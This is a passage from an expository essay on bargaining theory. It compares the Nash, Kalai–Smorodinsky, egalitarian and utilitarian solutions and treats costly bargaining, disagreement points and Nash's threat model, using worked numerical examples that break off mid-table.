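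Nakamura then looked for the weakest rationality condition that would rule out permanent disagreement. The published version, *Collective or individual rationality in the Nash bargaining solution* (2024), introduces a condition called possibility of utility gain, which requires at least one party to do better than its disagreement payoff in at least one bargaining problem. Nash's solution is the only one that satisfies this condition, Nash's conditions other than efficiency, and a requirement that small changes in the feasible set not cause large changes in the outcome.

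The continuity requirement excludes some strange rules. One of Nakamura's examples is a rule that compares the largest possible product of the parties' gains with the largest possible product of their losses, and selects the outcome with the larger product. Suppose two parties can share gains of up to 10, but could also end up below their disagreement payoffs. If each can lose up to 4, the products are 25 and 16, and each party gains 5. If each can lose up to 6, the products are 25 and 36, and each party loses 6. This rule satisfies the possibility of utility gain, but when the maximum loss passes 5, its outcome jumps from each party gaining 5 to each losing more than 5.

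*Weakest collective rationality and the Nash bargaining solution* (Anbarci and Sun, 2011) replaces Pareto optimality with a weaker condition, which excludes only the outcomes from which no change could make one party worse off without making another better off. Together with the other three conditions, it still leads to Nash's solution, which is Pareto optimal. Because the new condition excludes so little, the efficiency of the result must come mainly from scale invariance and independence.

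### When attending the talks costs something

Permanent disagreement can also arise when the parties bargain for themselves. Economists associate the opposite view with the Coase theorem, according to which parties with clear property rights will realize all gains from trade if bargaining costs nothing. Ronald Coase later said he had meant the theorem to show how unrealistic a world without such costs would be. In *Costly Bargaining and Renegotiation*, Anderlini and Felli (1999) studied what happens when bargaining has costs and both parties know everything relevant.

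The model is Rubinstein's game of alternating offers, except that both parties must pay to attend each round. The cost could be income they give up from other work. The parties decide separately whether to pay, and if either stays away, there are no talks until the next round.

Suppose Ana and Ben have their usual surplus of 50 to divide and a discount factor of 0.9, and that a round costs Ana 24 and Ben 5. They never agree, even though agreeing in the first round would leave 21 of the surplus after these costs.

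When Ben proposes, Ana has already spent her 24 whether or not she accepts, so he has to match only what she could get by waiting. At best, she could propose in the next round, leave Ben the 5 that covers his cost, and keep 45. After paying another 24, she would have 21, which is worth 18.9 now. Ben will therefore offer her no more than 18.9. Ana can foresee this, so she won't spend 24 to hear the offer.

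They can't solve this by agreeing only in rounds when Ana proposes. Ben would then always be the one responding, and Ana would only have to offer him what he could get by waiting for her next offer. Waiting would cost him another 5, and the delay would reduce the value of that offer. Any positive offer would therefore be worth more to him now than the same offer a round later, so Ana could always offer a little less, and Ben would not recover his 5.

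Economists call this a hold-up problem. A party has to spend something before the terms are settled, and the other party then has no reason to offer terms that cover the expense. If *S* is the surplus, *c*_A and *c*_B are the costs of attending a round, and δ_A and δ_B are the discount factors, an agreement is possible in equilibrium only if

δ_A(*S* − *c*_A − *c*_B) ≥ *c*_A and δ_B(*S* − *c*_A − *c*_B) ≥ *c*_B.

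The parties can reach an agreement only if what remains after both have paid their costs, discounted by one round, is at least as large as each party's own cost. Two parties with moderate costs may therefore agree, while a pair with the same total cost would not if one of them bore most of it.

An arbitrator using Nash's solution would give Ana 34.5 of the surplus and Ben 15.5, so that they split the 21 left after costs equally. Ben would gain 10.5 and would gladly promise Ana her share in advance, but they would have to negotiate that promise too. Agreement also depends on the procedure. If a fair coin decided who proposed after both had paid, Ana could expect about 25, enough to cover her 24, and agreement would be possible. If her cost were 30, the coin would not help, even though agreement would still leave 15 after costs.

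Low costs make agreement possible but don't guarantee it. If Ana's cost were 10, the first inequality would hold easily (31.5 against 10), and if she proposed first, the pair could agree at once on any division that gave her between 18.5 and 45 of the surplus. They could also delay for any number of rounds or never meet. They never meet if each expects the proposer to demand everything and the responder to accept, because the responder then has no reason to attend and the proposer would have nobody to bargain with. The same equilibrium exists when one party pays first and the other sees it, so it isn't simply a failure to coordinate. When the number of rounds is fixed in advance, never meeting is the only possible outcome, however small the costs are. The responder would get nothing in the last round and so would stay away. This makes the previous round effectively the last, and the same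 reasoning applies to each earlier round.

The successful agreements are also fragile. If the parties were sure to agree in every round, the proposer would offer just enough to make the responder indifferent between accepting and waiting. The responder could then skip the round, get an equally good deal later and save the cost of attending. To prevent this, the parties need a punishment for missing a round, such as refusing to meet again. Carrying out the punishment hurts both parties, so after a missed round they would rather forgive and start afresh. Anderlini and Felli model this temptation as a chance that both parties forget the earlier rounds. For any positive costs, the parties never agree if forgetting is likely enough.

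Forgetting is an odd way to represent renegotiation, and Anderlini and Felli present their result as only a first step. Lee and Sabourian (2005), in *Efficiency in Negotiation*, reached a similar conclusion without assuming forgetting. In their model, parties prefer the simpler of two plans that do equally well, and a plan is more complex if it prescribes more different ways of continuing after different events. With any positive cost of attendance, the parties never meet. In Busch and Wen's model, the parties play a game during every period of dispute. When talks are free and the parties are patient enough, the same preference for simplicity leaves only efficient or nearly efficient equilibria. With a small cost of attending the talks, it leaves only permanent disagreement.

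It is hard to believe that tiny costs make bargaining break down completely, as they do in the models, since people pay to attend meetings all the time. *Applications of the Coase Theorem* (2020) reviews laboratory experiments, starting with Hoffman and Spitzer's in 1982, and reports that the theorem holds under its original assumptions, but that transaction costs and time limits make an efficient bargain less likely. This supports the view that bargaining costs cause inefficiency, though a lower chance of success is much less severe than complete breakdown. The review also reports that with small stakes and no transaction costs, subjects tended to choose a fair allocation over an efficient one, so costs are not the only reason parties fail to reach an efficient outcome.

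### Whether the frontier sets a floor

Dan Felsenthal and Abraham Diskin instead use the efficient outcomes to work out what a rational party should accept. In *The Bargaining Problem Revisited* (1982), they argued from earlier experiments that bargainers sometimes base their strategies on a "minimum utility point" and are right to do so. In *Individual rationality and bargaining* (2007), Diskin and Felsenthal proposed a new reference point for Nash's solution. In their view, a party is not individually rational if it accepts less than its lowest payoff across all Pareto-optimal agreements, or less than it can obtain by acting alone.

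Suppose Carol and Dan can carry out one of two joint projects. One is worth 8 to Carol and 1 to Dan, and the other is worth 4 to Carol and 3 to Dan. Without an agreement, both get nothing. If they can use lotteries over these outcomes, the feasible set is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (8, 1) and (4, 3). The Pareto frontier is the side joining (8, 1) and (4, 3), where Carol's payoff plus twice Dan's is always 10.

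The lowest payoff Carol gets at any Pareto-optimal outcome is 4, and the lowest Dan gets is 1. The point (4, 1), which combines these two minimums, is called the Pareto meet minimum. Since neither party can get anything alone, it is also Diskin and Felsenthal's reference point.

If *x* is Carol's payoff and *y* is Dan's, Nash's solution measured from (0, 0) maximises *xy*. Since *x* + 2*y* = 10, the product is largest when *x* and 2*y* are both 5, which gives (5, 2.5). The pair can reach this point with a lottery that gives Carol's favourite project a one-in-four chance. Measured from (4, 1), the solution maximises (*x* − 4)(*y* − 1), where (*x* − 4) + 2(*y* − 1) = 4. This product is largest when *x* − 4 and 2(*y* − 1) are both 2, which gives (6, 2), a fair coin toss between the two projects. Moving the reference point from (0, 0) to (4, 1) therefore raises Carol's payoff by 1 and lowers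 Dan's by 0.5.

The floor has some appeal in this example. Any outcome that gives Carol less than 4 gives Dan less than 3, so he would do better with his own favourite project. But Carol is protected because Dan is rational, not because she would be irrational to accept less. If Dan foolishly made a final offer of (3, 2), Carol would get 3 by accepting and nothing by refusing. A threat to refuse would not be credible, and she would have no reason to regret accepting.

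In many problems the floor is the same as the disagreement point. The efficient splits of Ana and Ben's 100 run from (0, 100) to (100, 0), so the lowest efficient payoff is zero for both. Only the second part of Diskin and Felsenthal's requirement then has any effect, and it sets the floor at the disagreement point, (40, 10). The same happens whenever the parties can divide money freely. The floor is higher than the disagreement point only when a party prefers even its worst efficient outcome to no agreement.

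Adding a marginal option can also change the floor a lot. Suppose Carol and Dan discover a third project worth nothing to Carol and 3.1 to Dan. It is efficient, because nothing else gives Dan as much. Carol's floor drops from 4 to 0, so the new floor is (0, 1), and the solution measured from the floor moves from (6, 2) to (4, 3). Carol loses a third of her payoff because of a project that would give Dan only 0.1 more than his previous best option. Measured from (0, 0), Nash's solution remains (5, 2.5).

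This example also violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. The floor-based rule selects (4, 3) from the three projects, but without the third it selects (6, 2), although (4, 3) is still available. Diskin and Felsenthal acknowledge that their proposal requires changing two of Nash's axioms. Anyone who gives up independence to adopt the floor can no longer use Roth's derivation of efficiency, which relies on independence, and would have to assume efficiency directly.

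The floor also does not determine how much a party can hold out for. If Carol and Dan make alternating offers with a discount factor of 0.9, Carol proposes (5.26, 2.37) and Dan proposes (4.74, 2.63). Carol can therefore credibly refuse 4.5, although her floor is 4, and Dan can credibly refuse 2, although his floor is 1. Neither could do better elsewhere, but each can refuse because they expect to make the next proposal, which neither part of Diskin and Felsenthal's requirement takes into account. As the time between offers shrinks, the agreement approaches (5, 2.5), the solution measured from what the parties would get if they never agreed.

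A reference point based on the feasible set makes more sense when the parties do not know what would happen without an agreement. *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome* (Vartiainen, 2007) studies problems with no disagreement outcome and characterises a rule that determines the solution and the reference point together. Carol and Dan know that they would get nothing without an agreement, so they have less reason to use a different reference point.

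In *A Model of Pre-Game Communication*, Rabin (1994) considered two players who can talk for a long time before playing a game. He rejected the strong form of the hypothesis that communication leads to efficient equilibria, but proved that in every equilibrium each player gets at least its payoff from the Pareto-efficient Nash equilibrium that is worst for that player. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes a similar guarantee for programs that can read each other's code.

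A floor above zero can also protect parties from the hold-up problem. In Anderlini and Felli's model the parties divide a fixed sum, so a proposer in the final round can leave the responder with nothing. Carol and Dan can't do this to each other without lowering their own payoff. If attending costs each of them 0.5 and Dan proposes in the final round, he will propose his favourite project, which leaves Carol with 3.5 after her cost. If Carol proposes, Dan is left with 0.5. So either of them would attend after seeing the other pay, even if they expected the other to choose the project.

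## Choosing among the outcomes that everyone would accept

Ana would earn 40 alone, Ben would earn 10 alone, and together they would earn 100, so both would accept any efficient split that gave Ana between 40 and 90. The three best-known bargaining solutions all choose (65, 35), because each divides the gain from cooperation equally when the frontier is straight and both parties value money in proportion to its amount. We need a curved frontier to tell the solutions apart.

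Suppose Ana and Ben must split 100 dollars and get nothing without a deal. Ana's utility is the number of dollars she receives, but Ben's is now the square root of the number he receives. This makes Ben averse to risk. A coin toss between 100 dollars and nothing gives him an expected utility of 5, the same as 25 dollars for certain. If Ana gets *x* dollars, the payoffs are *x* and √(100 − *x*). Every division of the 100 dollars is efficient, and neither party would do better by refusing it.

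### Nash's solution

The product of gains that Nash's solution maximises is

(*u*_A − *d*_A)(*u*_B − *d*_B),

where *u* is a party's payoff from the agreement and *d* its disagreement payoff. Here the product is *x*√(100 − *x*). Moving a dollar from Ben to Ana raises her payoff by a fraction 1/*x*. It lowers his by about half of 1/(100 − *x*), since a small percentage change in a number changes its square root by half as much. The product is largest when these fractions are equal, which means *x* = 2(100 − *x*). Ana gets 66.7 dollars and Ben gets 33.3.

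Nash's four conditions were Pareto optimality, symmetry, scale invariance and independence of irrelevant alternatives. His proof that no other rule meets them starts by dividing all of Ana's payoffs by 66.7 and all of Ben's by 5.77, the square root of 33.3. Scale invariance allows this, and the proposed solution becomes (1, 1). In these units, no feasible pair of payoffs adds up to more than 2. If one did, some point on the line between it and (1, 1) would be feasible and have a product above 1, which is impossible because (1, 1) has the largest product. So the feasible set fits inside a larger, symmetric set in which payoffs can add up to 2 but no more. Symmetry and Pareto optimality require the rule to choose (1, 1) from that larger set. Since (1, 1) is also in the original set, independence requires the rule to choose it there too.

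Nash justified symmetry as an assumption of equal bargaining skill. He defended independence by arguing that two people who consider a bargain fair should be willing to promise each other not to pursue certain other bargains. The promise leaves them with a smaller set of options that still includes the fair bargain.

One of Nash's examples involves no money. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Given how much each values each item, the product of their gains is largest when Bill gives Jack everything but the box in return for the pen, the toy and the knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, but these numbers are on separate scales, so they do not show that Bill did better.

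Most objections to the solution concern independence. Suppose a new law prevents Ana from taking more than 80 of the 100 dollars. She was going to get 66.7 anyway, so Nash's solution does not change. Ben might object that 66.7 was a concession of a third when Ana could have asked for everything, but is a concession of only a sixth now that the most she can get is 80. Nakada and Nakamura (2025), in *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions*, quote William Thomson's version of this complaint: if the loss of options is skewed against one party, why should the compromise not move against that party?

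### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a rule under which it does move. It begins with each party's ideal payoff *a*, the most that party could get without pushing anyone below the disagreement payoff. The parties then receive the same fraction of their largest possible gains, and that fraction is as large as the feasible set allows:

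(*u*_A − *d*_A)/(*a*_A − *d*_A) = (*u*_B − *d*_B)/(*a*_B − *d*_B).

On a graph, the solution is the point where a straight line from the disagreement point to the pair of ideal payoffs meets the frontier. Ana's ideal payoff is 100 and Ben's is 10, so *x*/100 = √(100 − *x*)/10. If *s* is Ana's share of the money, this becomes *s* = √(1 − *s*), or *s*² + *s* − 1 = 0, which gives *s* ≈ 0.618. Ana gets 61.8 dollars and Ben gets 38.2. With the 80-dollar cap, Ana's ideal payoff falls to 80 and the rule gives her 54.2 dollars.

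Kalai and Smorodinsky kept Nash's other three conditions and replaced independence with individual monotonicity, which requires that a party not end up with less when the feasible set grows and the other party's ideal payoff stays the same. Nash's solution violates this. Suppose Erin and Frank can each get 100 by leaving the other with nothing, or can agree on a compromise worth 75 to each, and can also use lotteries. Nash's solution is the compromise. They then find a second compromise, worth 100 to Erin and 70 to Frank. Whatever Erin receives, Frank could now have more than before; if she kept 75, he could have 77.5. But Nash's solution is now (100, 70), so Frank loses 5. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, each of them goes from 75 to 76.9.

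The proof starts with a small set of outcomes and enlarges it, the reverse of Nash's. Kıbrıs presents it for two parties, in units that make the disagreement payoffs 0 and both ideal payoffs 1, so the solution gives both parties an equal amount *k*. The proof first considers only the outcomes that the parties can reach with lotteries over (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (*k*, *k*). That set is symmetric, so any rule that meets the conditions must select (*k*, *k*) from it. Restoring the other outcomes leaves the ideal payoffs unchanged, so by monotonicity neither party can lose. Since (*k*, *k*) is on the frontier of the full set, neither can gain without the other losing, and the rule must still select it.

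The rule's weakness is that it depends on payoffs nobody expects to receive. An option that is very good for one party can raise that party's share even if it is never chosen, so the parties have a reason to argue about which options were possible. Whether this is a flaw depends on whether a party's best possible payoff gives it any claim to a larger share.

*A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* observes that Nash's solution tends to react more strongly when one party has a bargaining advantage, and cites some experimental evidence that people prefer something closer to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Ana's shares of 66.7 and 61.8 fit the first observation. But her advantage comes from the shape of the frontier, and an advantage from a better alternative can have the opposite effect, as the calculations below show.

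Nakada and Nakamura offer a way to avoid choosing a single point. They object to the part of the independence condition that keeps outcomes tied. Suppose an arbitrator can't rank a fair outcome with modest payoffs against an unequal one with a high total, and accepts both. A third outcome then appears that gives everyone more than the fair one but still can't be ranked against the unequal one. The arbitrator would naturally accept the new outcome and the unequal one and drop the fair one. The standard condition for rules that can select several outcomes forbids this, because it requires that if one of the original pair stays, the other must stay too.

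With a weaker condition, the rule may select a range. One way to produce such a range is to use weighted versions of Nash's solution, which maximise

(*u*_A − *d*_A)^*w*(*u*_B − *d*_B)^(1 − *w*),

where *w* represents Ana's bargaining power. In the square-root example this gives Ana 200*w*/(1 + *w*) dollars. An arbitrator who is sure only that *w* lies between 0.4 and 0.6 could reject an outcome when every weight in that range favours the same alternative. The outcomes that remain give Ana between 57.1 and 75 dollars, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky figure is among them. This weakens the case for treating 66.7 as the uniquely rational answer, although the parties still need some other way to choose a figure.

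### Equal gains and the need for a common unit

A simpler idea is to give both parties the same gain. Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, studied this egalitarian solution along with a wider family of proportional solutions, in which the gains have some other fixed ratio. The egalitarian solution is the highest feasible point at which

*u*_A − *d*_A = *u*_B − *d*_B.

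For Ana and Ben, *x* = √(100 − *x*), so *x*² + *x* − 100 = 0 and *x* is 9.5. Ana gets 9.5 dollars and Ben gets 90.5, which gives each of them 9.5 units of utility.

This looks absurd because the units are arbitrary. Counting Ana's utility in cents instead of dollars multiplies her numbers by 100 without changing her preferences, but the rule would then give her about 10 cents. If her utility were one unit for every ten dollars, both parties' scales would run from 0 to 10 and she would get 61.8 dollars, the same as under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. The two rules also agree in Kıbrıs's tariff example, which has the same square-root frontier with both scales running from 0 to 1.

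A rule that equalises losses has the same problem. *Maximin Relative Improvement*, a 2026 paper on fair learning as a bargaining problem, describes an equal-loss solution, under which both parties fall short of their ideal payoffs by the same amount. In the original utility units, Ana's ideal is 100 and Ben's is 10, so the rule would give Ana 92.7 dollars and Ben 7.3, leaving each of them 7.3 units short. Equalising gains would instead give Ben nearly all the money. To justify either result, we would have to know that a unit of Ana's utility matters as much as a unit of Ben's, and their choices among gambles cannot establish that.

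If the parties do have a common unit for measuring gains, there is a strong argument for equal gains. The egalitarian solution is strongly monotonic, meaning that adding feasible outcomes never makes any party worse off, so neither party has a reason to oppose or hide new opportunities. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, by contrast, lifting the cap on Ana's share would reduce Ben's payment from 45.8 to 38.2 dollars. The egalitarian solution also gives the same final outcome whether the parties settle everything together or settle one part first and use the result as the disagreement point for the rest.

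Kıbrıs lists all the conditions that single out the egalitarian solution: strong monotonicity, symmetry, a weak form of Pareto optimality, and the requirement that adding a constant to a party's payoffs make no real difference. Pareto optimality has to be in its weak form because equal gains can leave one party with less than it could have had without reducing the other's payoff. If Erin could get up to 5 and Frank up to 8, whatever the other received, equal gains would give them 5 each, though Frank could have had 3 more without reducing Erin's payoff.

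In *Disagreement point monotonicity, transfer responsiveness, and the egalitarian bargaining solution*, Bossert (1994) defends comparisons of well-being between people on practical grounds, since arbitrators often argue that one group's loss would be less serious than another's. Arbitrators do argue this way, but they are relying on a judgment about well-being that has to come from outside the bargaining problem.

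### What a better alternative is worth

Suppose Ana would now get 40 dollars without a deal, while Ben would still get nothing. She can set the 40 aside, and the remaining 60 dollars pose the same problem on a smaller scale. Nash's solution gives her two thirds of the 60, for a total of 80 dollars. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives her 61.8 percent of it, for a total of 77.1. Her improved position has brought her 13.3 dollars under Nash's rule and 15.3 under the other. (These figures assume that 40 is a true disagreement payoff; as an outside option it would change nothing.)

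This illustrates disagreement point monotonicity, the condition that a party should not get less when its disagreement payoff rises while the feasible set and the other disagreement payoffs stay the same. Thomson showed in *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point* (1987) that the best-known solutions meet this condition. It makes the idea of leverage precise, since a party can improve its terms by improving what it would have without an agreement, even if it never uses that alternative. When two parties are on the frontier, one can gain only if the other loses, so Ana also benefits if Ben's alternative gets worse.

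A stronger version requires that nobody else benefit when one party's disagreement payoff rises. Bossert notes that Nash's and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions can violate it when there are three or more parties. Suppose three towns choose by lottery between a bridge, worth 1 to each of two towns, and a hospital, worth 1 to the third. Each town gets 0 if they don't agree. Nash's solution gives the bridge a probability of about 0.67. If one bridge town's disagreement payoff rises to 0.5, that probability rises to about 0.79, so the other bridge town gains too.

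The egalitarian solution satisfies the stronger version, but in this example it wastes part of one town's payoff. It first gives each town 0.5. After the change, the town with the better alternative gets 0.75 and the others get 0.25. The second bridge town would also value a 0.75 chance of a bridge at 0.75, so it has to throw away two thirds of that payoff to keep the gains equal.

Risk aversion affects leverage too. Suppose Ana and Ben are considering an even split, and Ana risks a collapse in the talks by holding out for 51 dollars. If she has no alternative to a deal, she would accept a risk of up to 2 percent to get the extra dollar. Ben would accept a risk of only 1 percent to keep it, because the 49th and 50th dollars add little to his utility. Ana can therefore press harder. As her share grows, the next dollar matters less to her and more to him, until she has 66.7 dollars and each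 would accept a risk of about 1.5 percent. If she then acquired an alternative worth 40 dollars, she would accept a risk of 3.6 percent for another dollar and could press for more.

Under both Nash's and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, a party gets more when its opponent becomes more averse to risk. Kıbrıs reports this general result, which Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981. It is plausible as a prediction but harder to defend as a recommendation, because an arbitrator who followed it would give Ben less money for being cautious. Ben would also gain by concealing his caution. If he could persuade an arbitrator who used Nash's solution that he valued money in proportion to its amount, he would get 50 dollars instead of 33.3. When one good is to be divided and everyone knows that each party wants more of it, each party's best strategy under Nash's rule is to appear as tolerant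 of risk as possible, and they end up dividing the good equally.

### When partial agreements change the alternative

So far the disagreement point has stayed fixed while the parties bargain. Esteban and Sákovics (2008), in *A theory of agreements in the shadow of conflict*, argue that this point should change as the parties settle parts of their dispute. Their model needs more information than Nash's because it uses a disagreement function, which gives the outcome of a conflict over any set of payoffs still in dispute.

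In one example, two siblings have to divide an inheritance of ten euros. If they fought over it, they would waste seven on lawyers' fees and similar costs, and the sibling with the more influential lawyer would get two euros and the other one. Both know that any agreement must give them at least that much, so they set those three euros aside and argue only about the other seven. A fight over the seven would waste four and leave them with another two euros and one euro, so any agreement must now give them at least four and two. They repeat this reasoning until nothing remains in dispute. Since the sibling with the more influential lawyer gets twice as much as the other at every step, the final division is 6.67 and 3.33 euros.

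Nash's solution starts from (2, 1), divides the remaining seven equally and gives the siblings 5.5 and 4.5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution does the same. Both solutions, like Esteban and Sákovics's approach, disregard outcomes that would leave a sibling worse off than a fight, but only Esteban and Sákovics then recalculate what a fight would yield. Recalculating makes sense only if the siblings would honour their partial agreement even after later talks failed. If a breakdown put the entire inheritance back in dispute, the disagreement point would remain (2, 1).

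The weaker sibling would get 1.17 more under Nash's solution, so he might prefer not to make partial agreements. But once talks had failed, he would get 2 from a fight limited to the seven euros and 1 from a fight over all ten. The stronger sibling would get 4 from the limited fight and 2 from the full one. Both would therefore want to limit the fight, so a threat to fight over all ten euros would not be credible. Esteban and Sákovics point out that countries at war agree not to bomb civilian targets, and that litigants sometimes settle part of a case before trial.

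The result also depends on how the cost of fighting varies with the sum in dispute. If a lawsuit always cost seven euros, a fight over the remaining seven would leave nothing, and the reasoning would stop after one step. The siblings would know only that they must get at least two euros and one euro respectively. To obtain a unique result, Esteban and Sákovics assume that at each step a conflict would leave at least one party noticeably better off than the worst agreement still possible for that party.

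On a straight frontier, and with conflicts that scale with what is at stake, the result is simple. If a conflict wastes a fraction β of any sum and gives party *i* a share α_*i* of what is left, the agreement in the shadow of conflict gives that party α_*i* of the whole. With *N* parties, Nash's solution gives it

(1 − β)α_*i* + β/*N*.

The more wasteful the conflict, the closer Nash's solution is to an equal division. In the other model, waste does not affect the shares, because the parties divide what they save by not fighting in proportion to what each would have won by fighting.

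*Disagreement point axioms and the egalitarian bargaining solution* (2011) uses the condition that moving the disagreement point towards the solution should not change the solution. This condition helps to show where the difference arises. If the siblings set aside equal sums, their disagreement point would move from (2, 1) towards (5.5, 4.5), and Nash's solution would not change. But a fight gives the stronger sibling twice as much as the weaker one, so each partial agreement moves the disagreement point in the stronger sibling's favour.

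Esteban and Sákovics also model a conflict in which each party's chance of winning depends on its strength and effort. Suppose one party is twice as strong as the other and the cost of effort is proportional to the cube of effort. In equilibrium both make the same effort, so the stronger party wins two thirds of the time. After subtracting the cost of effort, fighting is worth 59.3 percent of the prize to the stronger party and 25.9 percent to the weaker. Nash's solution divides the savings from not fighting equally. This returns each party's costs, so their shares equal their chances of winning, two thirds and one third. The agreement in the shadow of conflict gives the stronger party more, 69.6 percent, because the same effort uses up a larger part of the weaker party's expected winnings.

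The model suits lawsuits and territorial disputes better than it suits the original Ana and Ben. They could reach (80, 20) by similar reasoning, but their solo earnings come from separate work, and agreeing on part of the joint income wouldn't leave them less to fight over. Esteban and Sákovics present the model as an account of what parties of unequal power will agree to, and reserve moral judgment for the conditions that made the parties unequal.

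### Adding up the utilities

The utilitarian rule chooses the outcome with the largest sum of payoffs. In the square-root example, Ana would get 99.75 dollars and Ben would get 25 cents, because any money beyond that would add less to his utility than to hers. The rule does not use the disagreement point, so it can violate individual rationality. If Ben could get 10 dollars on his own, the rule would still assign him 25 cents, and he would refuse. Kıbrıs notes that limiting the choice to acceptable outcomes solves this. Ben would then get exactly 10 dollars, which satisfies the usual form of individual rationality but not the strict form.

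The parties can do better with side payments. Suppose the numbers in Nash's barter example are values in money. The largest total gain is 18, and one way to reach it is for Bill to give only the book and receive the pen, the toy and the knife. Bill then gains 18 and Jack gains nothing. If Jack also gave up his hat, which both value equally, the total would still be 18 but Jack would lose 2. If Jack keeps the hat, a payment of 9 from Bill leaves each of them with a gain of 9. This is also Nash's solution when the two can use money. Here, maximising the sum determines who gets which goods, and the payment makes the trade worthwhile for both.

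Peitler defends another version, relative utilitarianism, for cases where utilities have no common unit. It sets each party's disagreement payoff at 0 and ideal payoff at 1, considers only outcomes that leave nobody below 0, and maximises the sum of the rescaled payoffs. Ana gets 75 dollars if she has no alternative and 85 if she could get 40 by refusing.

| Rule | Ana's dollars if she gets 0 without a deal | Ana's dollars if she gets 40 without a deal |
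|---|---|---|
| Nash | 66.7 | 80 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 61.8 | 77.1 |
| Egalitarian, in the original units | 9.5 | 47.3 |
| Utilitarian, in the original units | 99.75 | 99.75 |
| Relative utilitarian | 75 | 85 |

Relative utilitarianism respects individual rationality in its usual form, but may leave a party with no reason to take part. If Ana and Ben both valued money in proportion to its amount, every division of a dollar would have the same sum, so the rule would permit giving the whole dollar to either. Peitler proves that no game can have exactly the rule's selections as its equilibrium outcomes in all such problems. Suppose a game had one equilibrium in which Ana took everything and another in which Ben did. If Ana played her strategy from the first and Ben played his from the second, neither could get more than zero by changing strategy. Both getting nothing would then be an equilibrium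 outcome, although the rule would not select it. The procedure that Peitler designed therefore leads only to those of the rule's selections that give every party a positive gain.

The argument for this rule assumes that a group should choose as consistently as a rational individual. Peitler requires, for example, that an outcome that is best when lotteries are unavailable still be among the best when they become available. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) concludes that the von Neumann–Morgenstern postulates, when applied to the group, rule out Nash's solution, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and any other rule that requires the parties to be treated symmetrically before a lottery is drawn.

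This objection is serious for an arbitrator who wants both that kind of fairness and a consistent group preference. Peitler would give up the symmetry, arguing that people who favour a coin toss may really care about the procedure. If losing a public toss hurts less than being passed over, the public toss is a better outcome for the parties, and a rational arbitrator can prefer it. The objection is weaker against Nash's solution as a prediction, because two people can strike a bargain without having a common preference, consistent or not, as long as each finds the deal better than holding out.

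### Which rule fits which situation

Nash's solution is the best starting point for predicting what two patient, well-informed parties will agree on through offers and counteroffers, because the alternating-offers model leads to it. If one party is more patient than the other, the weighted version is more suitable. The analyst should not adjust the weights to match the agreement the parties reached, since almost any split fits some choice of weights.

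An arbitrator who has no common unit of utility can use either Nash's solution or the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is better when the parties are still looking for better options, because under Nash's solution Frank would have had a reason to keep quiet about the compromise worth (100, 70). Nash's solution is better when the parties' best cases are fanciful or easy to exaggerate.

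Two firms that share the savings from a joint warehouse can measure their gains in money, so equal or proportional gains would suit them, especially if they expect to add projects later. If the parties to a dispute could fight over it piece by piece and would keep their partial agreements, the agreement in the shadow of conflict is the more informative prediction. Maximising the sum of utilities is appropriate when the winners can compensate the losers, or when the parties have committed to the rule over many decisions and each expects to gain overall. Otherwise, a party that does badly may leave.

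The choice between Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky may matter less than the disagreement payoffs. In the square-root example, the two rules' results differ by less than 5 dollars, while raising Ana's disagreement payoff from 0 to 40 changes either result by more than 13. An arbitrator with limited time would do better to check whether Ana could really get 40 without an agreement than to compare the two rules.

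## When a party can choose what it threatens

So far, each party's disagreement payoff has been a fixed amount, such as the 40 dollars Ana would get without a deal. But Ana also gets better terms if Ben's disagreement payoff falls. If she can lower it herself, the disagreement point depends on what the parties decide to threaten.

### Refusal and extortion

One way to distinguish refusing to take part from extortion is to compare the threatened outcome with the default, which is what the other party would have had without the encounter. A party that refuses to take part leaves the other at the default, while an extortionist threatens to push the other below it in order to get paid. A shopkeeper who won't sell a coat for less than 80 dollars is threatening to keep it, but a customer who turns him down goes home without a coat, as he would have if the shop didn't exist. If a gangster demands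 80 dollars a week to leave the shop's windows alone, a shopkeeper who turns him down ends up worse off than if the gangster had never come in.

A reputation for saying no hurts a customer, since nobody offers a good deal to someone known never to buy anything. The same reputation helps a shopkeeper facing extortion, because threatening her is pointless if everyone knows she never pays protection money.

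However, people often disagree about the default. Suppose a factory offers to stop polluting a river if the village downstream pays. The offer is a sale if the factory has a right to pollute, but extortion if the village has a right to clean water. A photographer who sells an adulterous couple his pictures of them is a blackmailer if he followed them, but perhaps not if they happened to walk into a street scene he could have sold elsewhere. The distinction also doesn't separate good causes from bad ones. If the default is that customers keep shopping as usual, many civil rights boycotts were extortion, even though they sought fair treatment.

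The payoffs alone can't show which default is right. An analyst can take a default from law or morality, or use none and count everything the parties can do to each other.

### Nash's model of threats

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, took the second approach. Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, summarise the model in two stages. First, each party independently chooses a threat, which may be a lottery over its possible actions, and the payoffs from carrying out both threats become the disagreement point. The parties then receive the payoffs that Nash's bargaining solution selects given that point. Each party therefore chooses the threat that will bring it the best agreement, given the other's threat. Since the agreement is always efficient, any change that improves it for one party makes it worse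 for the other, and all equilibria give the same payoffs.

The calculation is simple when the parties can pay each other and value money in proportion to its amount. Let *M* be the most that Row and Column can earn together, and let *d*_R and *d*_C be their payoffs if both carry out their threats. Nash's solution gives Row its disagreement payoff plus half the surplus:

*d*_R + (*M* − *d*_R − *d*_C)/2 = *M*/2 + (*d*_R − *d*_C)/2.

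Column gets *M*/2 − (*d*_R − *d*_C)/2. So Row wants *d*_R − *d*_C to be as large as possible and Column wants it to be as small as possible, which makes their choice of threats a zero-sum game. If *v* is the difference when both choose their threats optimally, Row gets *M*/2 + *v*/2 and Column gets *M*/2 − *v*/2.

Subtracting Column's payoff from Row's in the game of leaving and attacking gives these differences:

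| | Column leaves | Column attacks |
|---|---|---|
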